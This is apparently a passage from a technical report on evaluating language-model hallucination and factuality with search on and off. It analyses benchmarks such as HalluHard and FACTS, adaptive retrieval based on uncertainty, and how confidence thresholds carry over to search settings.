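Search can lower the error rate by changing which claims a model makes. Suppose a closed-book biography contains 12 general claims, such as nationality and profession, and 8 specific ones, such as dates. All the general claims are right, but half the specific ones are wrong, so the error rate is 4/20, or 20%. With search on, the model writes the same 12 general claims but only 2 specific ones, one of them wrong. The error rate falls to 1/14, or about 7%, although half the specific claims are still wrong.

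Search can also add claims that are beside the point. PerplexityAI averaged 40.8 claims per biography, compared with 34.7 for ChatGPT. Annotators judged about 16% of PerplexityAI's claims irrelevant, partly because it copied search results that had little to do with the person. FActScore counts these as failures. Leaving them out would raise PerplexityAI's score from 71.5% to about 85% and ChatGPT's from 58.3% to about 65%, so the gap between them would grow from 13 points to 21. (These are different systems, so the gap isn't a measure of what search contributes.)

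Min and colleagues recommend reporting the abstention rate and the average number of claims along with the score. When comparing settings, asking for the same details in both runs, such as birthplace, education and first job, also helps. Most claims in one answer will then have a counterpart in the other, so the evaluator can build the same right-to-wrong table as for short questions.

### HalluHard

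HalluHard, a benchmark that Fan and colleagues published in February 2026, checks claims together with their citations. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model reads the conversation and asks a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so the tested model gives three answers in total. Models have to cite a source in the text for each factual claim, except in programming, where sources are rarely available.

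To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the three cited fields and graded five randomly chosen claims per answer. The judge, a smaller GPT-5 model, can search up to five times per claim and, unlike SAFE, opens web pages and PDFs. It then makes two checks:

- **Reference:** the cited source exists and the details of the citation are correct.
- **Content:** the source fully supports the claim.

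One test claim stated that SimpleQA's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge and cited the SimpleQA paper. The paper is real, but its questions are meant to have answers that don't change, so the claim passes the reference check but fails the content check.

A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. This standard is much stricter than truth. The judge once rejected a reference because the citation gave the article's last page as 644 instead of 645. That strictness and the harder questions help explain why the failure rates are so far above the roughly 1% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 on LongFact.

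For programming, the judge looks for packages and functions that don't exist and fails the whole answer if it finds any. The last column below therefore gives the percentage of answers that failed, while the other columns give the percentage of claims that failed. Arrows show the change from search off to search on.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5 → 35.6 | 75.3 → 52.6 | 74.0 → 48.8 | 32.2 → 15.8 |
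| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 → 33.0 | 84.0 → 29.6 | 85.6 → 29.2 | 25.7 → 29.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, search off | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 |
| GPT-5 Thinking, search off | 46.9 | 87.3 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner, search off | 55.7 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 74.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, search off | 67.1 | 92.9 | 95.7 | 62.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, search off | 70.0 | 93.5 | 95.0 | 61.8 |
| GPT-5-nano, search off | 77.3 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 71.0 |

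Newer models have replaced most of these. The only models Fan and colleagues tested both with and without search were GPT-5.2 Thinking and Opus 4.5, and search reversed their ranking in all four fields. In the three cited fields, GPT-5.2 did better than Opus without search and worse with it. In programming, Opus did better without search and GPT-5.2 did better with it. On average, search lowered the failure rate from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 and from 60.0% to 30.2% for Opus.

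Some of the smaller changes may be noise. GPT-5.2's legal rate rose by two points with search, but without search it varied between 25.7% and 33.5% depending on reasoning effort. The large drops for research and medicine are much less likely to be noise.

The two checks show what search improved. These figures, calculated from the published rates, are percentages of all graded claims about research papers.

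| Model and setting | Source missing or wrongly cited | Real source that doesn't support the claim | Passed both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, search off | 28 | 47 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, search on | 6 | 46 | 47 |
| Opus 4.5, search off | 39 | 45 | 16 |
| Opus 4.5, search on | 7 | 23 | 70 |

Search nearly eliminated bad references in both models. Among claims that cited a real source, the share that the source didn't support fell from about 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 24% for Opus. But with search on, many more claims cited a real source, so the share of all GPT-5.2 claims that cited a real but unsupportive source hardly changed, at almost half.

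Fan and colleagues suggest that the models couldn't open many papers, which are often available only as PDFs. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Opus tended to cite encyclopedias, which are easier to read. Encyclopedias are also easier for the judge, which reads only about 1,500 words of evidence per claim, so some of the gap between the models may come from the grading. In a check of ten answers about research, the judge agreed with human annotators on 97% of references but only 88% of content verdicts. The two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of content verdicts.

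HalluHard also grades only claims with a citation. If search leads a model to cite sources for more of its statements, the judge grades a different part of the answer with search than without it. Taking five claims per answer stops long answers from dominating the rate, but it doesn't correct for this difference or for a change in the kinds of claims the model makes.

### Later turns

In the three cited fields, failure rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues think the models were building on their own earlier mistakes. In the research questions, GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect first-turn references in later answers, and Opus repeated 10 of 256. These repeats are probably too rare to account for the whole rise. The follow-up questions may also have been harder, since the model writing them was instructed to be specific. Asking the third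 question in a new conversation would distinguish between the two explanations.

In programming, failure rates fell over the three turns. Fan and colleagues explain that the conversations began with broad requests and narrowed to fixing a particular function, which gave the models fewer chances to make things up.

The follow-up questions depend on the model's answers, so a conversation with search on soon diverges from the one with search off, and only the first turns can be compared directly. To compare later turns, an evaluator should write the follow-up questions in advance and use them in both runs.

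Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions about obscure or invented subjects, and the models abstained much more often than in the long conversations. In art and research, where obscure real works and invented ones shared the same question templates, models were more likely to abstain on the invented works. A test that uses only invented subjects could therefore make a model look more cautious than it is.

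### Claims from search and claims from memory

In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (September 2026), Amani, Lee and colleagues examined real conversations donated by 613 users of four chatbots. They split each answer that used search into claims and looked for a page that supported each claim. GPT-4o-mini, with web search, then scored the claims for factuality from 1 to 5.

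| Chatbot | Source cited next to the claim | Source cited elsewhere in the answer | Search result not cited | No supporting page found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.47 | 3.35 | 3.33 | 2.84 |
| Claude | 3.92 | 3.53 | 3.64 | 3.31 |
| Grok | 4.40 | 4.35 | 4.26 | 3.40 |
| DeepSeek | 4.17 | 4.31 | 4.16 | 3.92 |

Amani and colleagues attribute the claims in the last column to the models' memory. Grok's claims in that column scored 3.40, compared with 4.26 for its claims that matched an uncited search result. The difference of 0.86 doesn't measure the effect of search, because the two groups contain different claims. A model may rely on memory when the pages don't cover something, and claims about those things may be harder to get right. The grader also searches the web, so it can more easily confirm a claim that has a supporting page. Some claims in the last column may be opinions, which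 the instructions for splitting answers allowed, or conclusions that the model drew from several pages.

A separate experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of search. Amani and colleagues sent 1,000 users' prompts to newer models. When a model chose to search, they reran that prompt on the same model with search off.

| Model | Prompts | Factuality, off → on | Completeness, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
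| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 2.81 → 3.50 | 2.56 → 3.52 |
| Grok 4.3 | 766 | 3.30 → 3.81 | 3.57 → 4.13 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 2.50 → 3.13 | 2.91 → 3.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.41 → 3.29 | 3.30 → 3.47 |

Search raised factuality scores for three models and slightly lowered Claude's, by 0.12. Completeness rose for all four, so Claude may have made a few more errors because it covered more. However, the factuality scores are not very reliable, and Claude's drop is too small to trust. When three people rated 30 of the answers for factuality, their agreement was no better than chance by one standard measure (a weighted kappa of 0.005).

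### Testing for invented addresses

Amani and colleagues also tested whether the web addresses in the chatbots' citations were real. Their program requests each address and counts it as valid if the page loads. If the site reports that the page doesn't exist, the program looks for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. If it finds one, it classifies the address as dead, meaning that it once worked. Otherwise, the address was probably invented. Timeouts, blocked requests and server errors count as unknown.

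The program classified as invented 2.0% of the 159,580 addresses that ChatGPT cited from its search results, and 1.0% of the 8,930 that weren't in the results. A model can't have invented an address that the search engine gave it, so most of the 2.0% were probably real pages that disappeared before anyone archived them. The test's error rate may therefore be around 2%, which is too high to show whether ChatGPT invents 1% of the addresses it writes from memory. Claude's rate for addresses outside the search results was 3.1%, but that is only 8 out of 259.

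All these addresses come from answers that used search, so they don't show how often a model invents sources closed-book. HalluHard found reference failure rates of 28% and 39% without search, which suggests that inventing sources is far more common closed-book, although those rates also count real sources cited with a wrong detail.

Even a working link doesn't show that the page supports the claim. In the answers that Min and colleagues collected from PerplexityAI, 36.0% of supported sentences had a citation, and so did 37.6% of unsupported ones.

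### What to record for each claim

A grader should record truth, the existence of the source and support from the source separately, because a single "hallucination" label makes it impossible to recover them later. For the Rosenblatt question, the records for one claim might look like this if the model found the misprinted list:

| Record | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, rewritten to stand alone | Michio Sugeno received the award in 2010 | John Hopfield received the award in 2010 |
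| Kind of claim | Specific name | Specific name |
| Turn | 1 | 1 |
| True, false, debatable or not established | True | False |
| Grader's evidence | The award's official list, saved with the date | The same list |
| Did the model open that page? | No | No |
| Source the model cited | A book, from memory | The misprinted list |
| Does the cited source exist? | No | Yes |
| Does it support the claim? | Not applicable | Yes |

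HalluHard's rule would fail the true claim because its cited book is invented, and would pass the false claim if the judge relied on the cited page. A test of truth alone would pass the true claim and fail the false one. "Not established" needs its own label because finding no evidence for a claim doesn't show that it is false. Technical failures also need a separate label, since a page that the grader couldn't open may still support the claim.

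For each answer, the grader should also record the total number of claims, how many have a citation, and any abstentions, including partial ones such as "I couldn't confirm the year". If the grader checks only a sample of the claims, they can estimate the number of errors in the whole answer by multiplying the sample's error rate by the total number of claims.

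## Judging whether a result in one setting predicts the other

An evaluator often has results for one setting and needs to make a decision about the other. A company choosing a model to use with a search tool may find only closed-book scores. It might use those scores to guess which model will be most accurate with search or which will abstain most often. It might also hope that a model's calibration, or a threshold based on its confidence, will carry over to the open-book setting. The evidence supports some of these inferences much better than others.

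Google's FACTS suite has the most useful public data on accuracy and abstention. Cheng and colleagues tested the same 15 models on closed-book questions (FACTS Parametric), questions with a search tool (FACTS Search) and requests about a supplied document (FACTS Grounding).

### How the three tests work

FACTS Parametric has 2,104 short questions on subjects that interest many users, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files* (Tommy Morgan). Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the reference answers using search, and Cheng and colleagues kept a question only if a Wikipedia page in the search results supported the draft. They then had five open-weight models try to answer from memory, and sent human checkers only the questions that all five got wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro grades each answer from a tested model by comparing it with the reference three times, and the three grades are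 averaged.

FACTS Search has 1,884 questions, most of which take more than one step. About half replace a name with a description, so that a question about John Lennon's birthplace becomes one about the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse. Others link facts from Google's Knowledge Graph or from several Wikipedia pages. People wrote 328 of the questions, which were meant to need more than one search. Cheng and colleagues then removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly without search. All the models use the Brave search engine, and Gemini 2.0 Flash grades the answers.

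In FACTS Grounding, the model writes a long response using only the supplied document. The response fails if any claim in it lacks support, or if it doesn't properly address the request. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 judge each response separately, and the score is the average of their results.

Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data-science competitions, runs the tests and keeps some of the questions private, according to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025).

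### Accuracy

The first three columns of figures give the percentages for Parametric, then Search. The percentage of wrong answers is what remains after subtracting correct answers and abstentions, so for Parametric it includes any answers the grader couldn't decide on.

| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Grounding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 → 83.8 | 1.4 → 4.4 | 22.2 → 11.8 | 69.0 |
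| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 → 63.9 | 1.9 → 12.6 | 34.9 → 23.5 | 74.2 |
| Grok 4 | 58.5 → 75.3 | 7.9 → 5.4 | 33.6 → 19.3 | 54.7 |
| o3 | 57.0 → 74.8 | 1.9 → 7.3 | 41.1 → 17.9 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 → 77.7 | 13.3 → 9.1 | 31.0 → 13.2 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.5 → 64.6 | 3.8 → 3.7 | 44.7 → 31.7 | 45.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.2 → 62.4 | 11.3 → 13.0 | 45.5 → 24.6 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.2 → 65.0 | 29.9 → 26.9 | 36.9 → 8.1 | 54.8 |
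| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.6 → 60.0 | 5.1 → 21.5 | 64.3 → 18.5 | 69.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.5 → 73.2 | 14.0 → 16.9 | 55.5 → 9.9 | 62.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.9 → 69.8 | 31.3 → 22.2 | 39.8 → 8.0 | 61.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.4 → 66.2 | 10.5 → 7.2 | 69.1 → 26.6 | 29.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.3 → 66.3 | 45.1 → 22.6 | 34.6 → 11.1 | 56.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 → 67.9 | 67.6 → 22.5 | 16.4 → 9.6 | 58.3 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.7 → 67.3 | 14.4 → 20.9 | 69.9 → 11.8 | 43.1 |

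The two tests use different questions, so the arrows don't measure the effect of search. They do allow a comparison of how the models rank. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. For *n* models, with *d* the difference between a model's two ranks,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

For accuracy, the squared rank differences add up to 428, which gives a Spearman correlation of 1 − 2,568/3,360, or 0.24. The correlations here and below are new calculations from the published tables, and Cheng and colleagues do not report them.

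| Measure | Rank correlation between Parametric and Search |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.24 |
| Attempted accuracy | −0.03 |
| Wrong-answer rate | 0.32 |
| Abstention rate | 0.79 |
| Omniscience hallucination rate | 0.69 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model on both tests, but Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from second to thirteenth and GPT-5 mini rose from fourteenth to seventh. With only 15 models, the correlation of 0.24 has a 95% confidence interval of very roughly −0.3 to 0.7. Small differences can also move a model several places on Search, where ten models scored between 60% and 70%, most with a margin of error of about two points. Scores on Parametric range from 16% to 76%.

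Rankings were more consistent across the two tests when a large model was compared with its smaller relative. On both tests, GPT-5 beat GPT-5 mini, Grok 4 beat Grok 4 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Flash, and o3 beat o4-mini. The gaps were 33 to 43 points on Parametric but only 4 to 10 on Search. Someone who used the closed-book scores to decide whether a smaller model was good enough for a search product would probably overestimate the loss of accuracy.

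A result in one setting is a less reliable predictor of the other when a new version of a model is released. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored about three points below Opus 4.1 on Parametric (closed-book) but eight points above it on Search (open-book).

### Abstention

A model that abstained more than others on Parametric usually did so on Search too, with a rank correlation of 0.79. Part of this could come from knowledge, because a model that knows less has more questions to abstain on. The Omniscience rate removes some of that effect by counting only the questions the model failed to get right, and its correlation is still 0.69. A model's tendency to guess or abstain when it lacks an answer therefore seems to carry over fairly well from one setting to the other, at least in how models rank against each other.

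The abstention rates themselves don't carry over from one setting to the other. Abstention rose for seven models and fell for eight between Parametric and Search, and the range across models shrank from 1–68% to 4–27%. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 5.1% of the Parametric questions but 21.5% of the Search questions. A developer who had seen only the closed-book figure would not have expected a product to leave about a fifth of such questions unanswered.

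GPT-5 mini's abstention rate fell the most, from 67.6% to 22.5% on Search. Its wrong-answer rate also fell, from 16.4% to 9.6%, but its Omniscience hallucination rate rose from about 20% to 30%. That rate divides wrong answers by all questions not answered correctly, and the model's much higher accuracy on Search made that total smaller. GPT-5 mini was the only one of the 15 models with a higher Omniscience rate on Search, although it had one of the lowest wrong-answer rates on both tests.

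A low closed-book abstention rate is also not enough to predict how many false answers a model will give with search. Grok 4 Fast had the highest wrong-answer rate on Parametric, 69.9%, but its rate on Search was only 11.8%, the same as Gemini 3 Pro's. It abstained somewhat more on Search, but most of the drop came from answering 67% of the questions correctly instead of 16%.

These results can partly guide predictions about a newer model that has only a closed-book score. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86% for GPT-5.5 on AA-Omniscience, compared with a hallucination rate of 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. It would be reasonable to expect GPT-5.5 to guess more readily than Opus 4.7 when a search fails, but these scores aren't enough to predict that its hallucination rate would still be 86% with search, or that it would be the more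 accurate of the two.

### Supplied documents and search

Results with supplied documents can differ from results with search as much as they differ from closed-book results. Grounding has a rank correlation of 0.28 with Parametric and 0.04 with Search. o3 came fourth on both Parametric and Search but fourteenth on Grounding, with a score of 36.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash came ninth on Parametric, second on Grounding and last on Search.

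Part of the reason is that Grounding measures faithfulness instead of truth, so a correct fact that o3 adds from memory makes its response fail. The all-or-nothing rule also penalises long responses. If 2% of a model's claims lack support, and the errors are independent, a response with 20 claims passes about 67% of the time and one with 50 claims about 36%. The FACTS results don't show whether o3 added more outside facts or wrote more.

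The judges are another source of uncertainty. Cheng and colleagues tested them on 320 responses that people had rated. The published precision and recall imply that 252 of these were properly grounded and 68 weren't. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 33 of the 68 bad responses and 42 of the good ones, while GPT-5 rejected 46 of the bad and 69 of the good. If they make mistakes at the same rates on the leaderboard, a model that never made an unsupported claim would score about 78%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which leads with 74.2%, may therefore have little room to improve its score.

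Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash account for much of the disagreement between Grounding and Search. They came first and second on Grounding but near the bottom on Search, and without them the correlation between the two tests rises from 0.04 to 0.54. There is good reason to suspect that the Search test was unfair to at least one of them.

### How the question sets affect the comparison

Cheng and colleagues removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search, so that model could answer almost none of the remaining questions from memory. Other models may still have been able to answer some of them. Before this final filter, earlier Gemini models scored 30% without search and 38% with it on the largest group of Search questions, so many of those questions didn't require search.

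Such a filter could put the model used to build it at a disadvantage. Suppose two equally good models can each answer 200 of 1,000 candidate questions without search, and 120 of these are the same. The researchers remove the 200 that the first model can answer. The second model can still answer 80 of the remaining 800. If search lets each model answer 60% of the questions it otherwise couldn't, and introduces no new errors, the first scores 60% and the second 64%. On the full set, both would have scored 68%. A four-point difference is enough to move a model several places in the middle of the Search ranking. The filter could also have put Gemini 2.5 Pro at a disadvantage if it can answer many of the same questions as Flash without search, though nobody has measured that overlap.

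The accuracy correlation between Parametric and Search is 0.24. It rises to 0.26 without Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.47 without both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 without any of the three Gemini models. The filter may explain some of the disagreement, but the closed-book ranking still predicts the Search ranking poorly without the models it is most likely to have affected.

Other differences between the tests could lower the correlation. Parametric questions need one fact, while most Search questions need several, so a model can fail on Search because it plans badly. The tests also use different Gemini models as graders. On Parametric, a panel of models from Google, OpenAI and xAI produced the same ranking as Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, which makes bias in that grader a less likely explanation.

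The published scores aren't always consistent. The main FACTS table lists "Claude 4.5 Sonnet Thinking" at 74.5% on Search, while the detailed table lists "Claude 4.5 Sonnet" at 69.8%. These may be runs with different reasoning settings. Using the higher score moves the model up only one place and changes the correlation to 0.23, but a 4.7-point difference is large for anyone choosing between two particular models.

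Running both question sets with search off and on would separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the setting. If the models ranked much the same on the Parametric questions with search on as with it off, most of the disagreement with FACTS Search would come from the questions. The public sets are large enough for this test, with 1,052 Parametric and 890 Search questions, but the evaluator would need to block pages that contain the answers. The system cards and HalluHard show that models can change rank between settings on the same questions, so the setting probably accounts for some of the disagreement.

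Newer FACTS results are hard to verify. In March 2026, The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that follows AI leaderboards, ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on both Search (85.56%) and Parametric (78.93%). Another issue put Gemini 2.5 Pro first on Parametric with 63.21%, which can't be right if the 78.93% score still stood. The newsletter also gave 3.1 Pro the highest overall score, 67.71%, although Gemini 3 Pro had scored 68.8% in December. Even if one model did lead both tests, that would be little evidence that the other models rank in the same order on each.

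### Closed-book uncertainty as a signal to search

A system can answer from memory when the model is confident and search only when it isn't. This saves searches and may avoid some of the harm from bad pages. The approach assumes that closed-book confidence predicts where search will help.

In *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on six sets of 500 questions. They compared 27 measures of uncertainty, most of them based on token probabilities or on agreement between repeated answers. For each measure, they trained a classifier to predict whether the closed-book answer was correct, and retrieved Wikipedia passages when it predicted an error. The column for uncertain answers gives the best measure for each set.

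| Questions | Accuracy, never retrieving | Accuracy, always retrieving | Accuracy, retrieving if uncertain | Average retrievals per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 66.2% | 0.28 |
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 0.81 |
| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 31.8% | 0.96 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 41.4% | 0.99 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8% | 37.4% | 38.4% | 0.98 |
| Musique | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.4% | 0.99 |

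The method clearly helped only on TriviaQA, where the model knew most of the answers and unnecessary passages did some harm. On four of the other sets, it retrieved for nearly every question, so it was almost the same as always retrieving. Choosing the best of 27 measures after seeing the results also overstates the method's benefit, and the 2.6-point gain over never retrieving on TriviaQA amounts to only 13 questions.

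The underlying signal, mean entropy, measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It was moderately good at telling right closed-book answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.74. High accuracy also doesn't prove that a system searches when it needs to. DRAGIN, a more complex method that retrieves repeatedly while writing, had the highest TriviaQA accuracy (66.6%), but its AUROC there was 0.52, hardly better than chance.

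Moskvoretskii and colleagues also trained the classifier on one question set and used it on another. Accuracy usually fell by less than 4%, but the classifier got worse at predicting what the model knew, and the system retrieved more often. This tests transfer between question sets, so it doesn't show that a closed-book threshold would work on answers written with search.

Overconfidence is a bigger obstacle in *When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024), which asked older models, including GPT-4, to answer questions and report whether they were certain. Without documents, GPT-4 correctly answered 59.2% of 500 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. It reported being uncertain on only 13.6% of the questions, and flagged only about a quarter of its wrong answers. The table compares always giving GPT-4 a document with giving it one only when it reported being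 uncertain.

| Source of the document | Accuracy, always given | Accuracy, given only if uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 57.2% | 61.0% |
| Search by meaning | 69.8% | 62.2% |
| Page chosen because it contains the answer | 86.6% | 67.6% |

Relying on GPT-4's uncertainty helped when the search was poor, because it kept most of the bad documents away from the model. When the documents were good, it lost most of the benefit of using them. Someone who tested the method with only one search engine could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

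Ni and colleagues improved the results by asking the model to explain its answer. With search by meaning, GPT-4 then reached 68.8% accuracy while retrieving for 20.8% of questions, close to the 69.8% it reached when retrieving for every question. But asking for an explanation had raised its closed-book accuracy to 66.6%, so most of the improvement came from the prompt. For a fair comparison, the model would also need to explain its answers when retrieving for every question.

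Even with perfectly calibrated closed-book confidence, deciding when to search requires estimates of *r*, the chance that search corrects a wrong answer, and *s*, the chance that it spoils a right one. If accuracy is the only concern, searching on a single question is worthwhile when *q*, the chance that the closed-book answer is right, is below *r*/(*r* + *s*), the break-even point given earlier for a whole set of questions.

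With a good search engine, where *r* is 0.6 and *s* is 0.1, the system should search whenever *q* is below 0.86. With a poor one, where *r* and *s* are both 0.2, it should search only when *q* is below 0.5. When *q* is 0.7, the system should therefore search with the good engine but not with the poor one. Closed-book tests can estimate *q*, but only a paired test can estimate *r* and *s*.

### Carrying calibration and thresholds over to search

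FACTS doesn't record the models' confidence, so it can't show whether calibration carries over. The experiments described earlier give good reason to doubt that it does. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, the same models were overconfident when given ten irrelevant passages and mostly underconfident when one of the ten was helpful, so a closed-book calibration score can't predict both results.

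The danger is greatest when a system uses confidence to decide which answers to show. Suppose a company wants no more than 10% of the answers it shows to be wrong. It tests its model closed-book on 1,000 questions, decides to show answers with a confidence of at least 0.80, and later adds search. Here are the invented results:

| Confidence | Closed-book answers | Closed-book correct | Answers with search | Correct with search |
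|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 120 | 114 | 400 | 372 |
| 0.80 to 0.94 | 180 | 162 | 450 | 325 |
| Below 0.80 | 700 | 210 | 150 | 45 |
| All | 1,000 | 486 | 1,000 | 742 |

The threshold worked closed-book, where the company would have shown 300 answers, 24 of them wrong (8%). With search, it shows 850 answers, 153 of them wrong (18%). Accuracy rose from 49% to 74%, but users see more than six times as many wrong answers because search made the model more confident on many questions without giving it the right answer.

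The company could raise the threshold to 0.95. It would show 400 answers, 28 of them wrong (7%), but it would withhold 325 correct answers from the middle group. It might do better by also checking whether the retrieved text contains enough information to answer the question. Suppose 680 of the 850 answers with a confidence of at least 0.80 came from sufficient context, and 646 of those were right. Showing only these 680 would keep the error rate at 5% and give users 280 more answers than the higher threshold. In practice, mistakes in judging whether the text is sufficient would add some errors.

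A threshold can also become too strict. If helpful passages make the model underconfident, the old threshold will withhold answers that are nearly always right. The wrong-answer rate alone wouldn't reveal this, so the company has to check coverage too.

### Testing transfer on one's own system

An evaluator with access to both settings can test these inferences directly, using questions like those the system will receive.

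1. Decide which inference matters and how large an error would change the decision. Choosing between two models requires a different test from setting a threshold.
2. Collect several hundred questions with reference answers, split them randomly into two halves, and run every candidate model on all of them with search off and on. Keep the instructions on abstaining the same.
3. With only two or three models, skip the rank correlation and compare the difference between the models in each setting. A lead of eight points closed-book and one point with search means that the closed-book test chose the right model but greatly exaggerated its advantage. A confidence interval for each difference shows whether even the one-point lead is reliable.
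4. For abstention, count how many closed-book abstentions became answers and how many answers became abstentions.
5. Choose a threshold from the closed-book results on the first half, then apply it unchanged to the search results on the second half. Choose another threshold from the search results on the first half, and apply that to the second half too. Comparing the error rates and coverage shows the cost of reusing the closed-book threshold.
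6. Check the errors separately for sufficient and insufficient text, and repeat the test with deliberately worse documents.

The second half needs enough answers above the threshold to test the limit. If the system shows 200 answers and 10% are wrong, the standard error is about two percentage points, so the evaluator can't reliably tell an error rate of 8% from one of 10%. With 2,000 answers, the standard error falls to about 0.7 points. The evaluator also has to repeat the test after changing the model, the prompt or the search engine.
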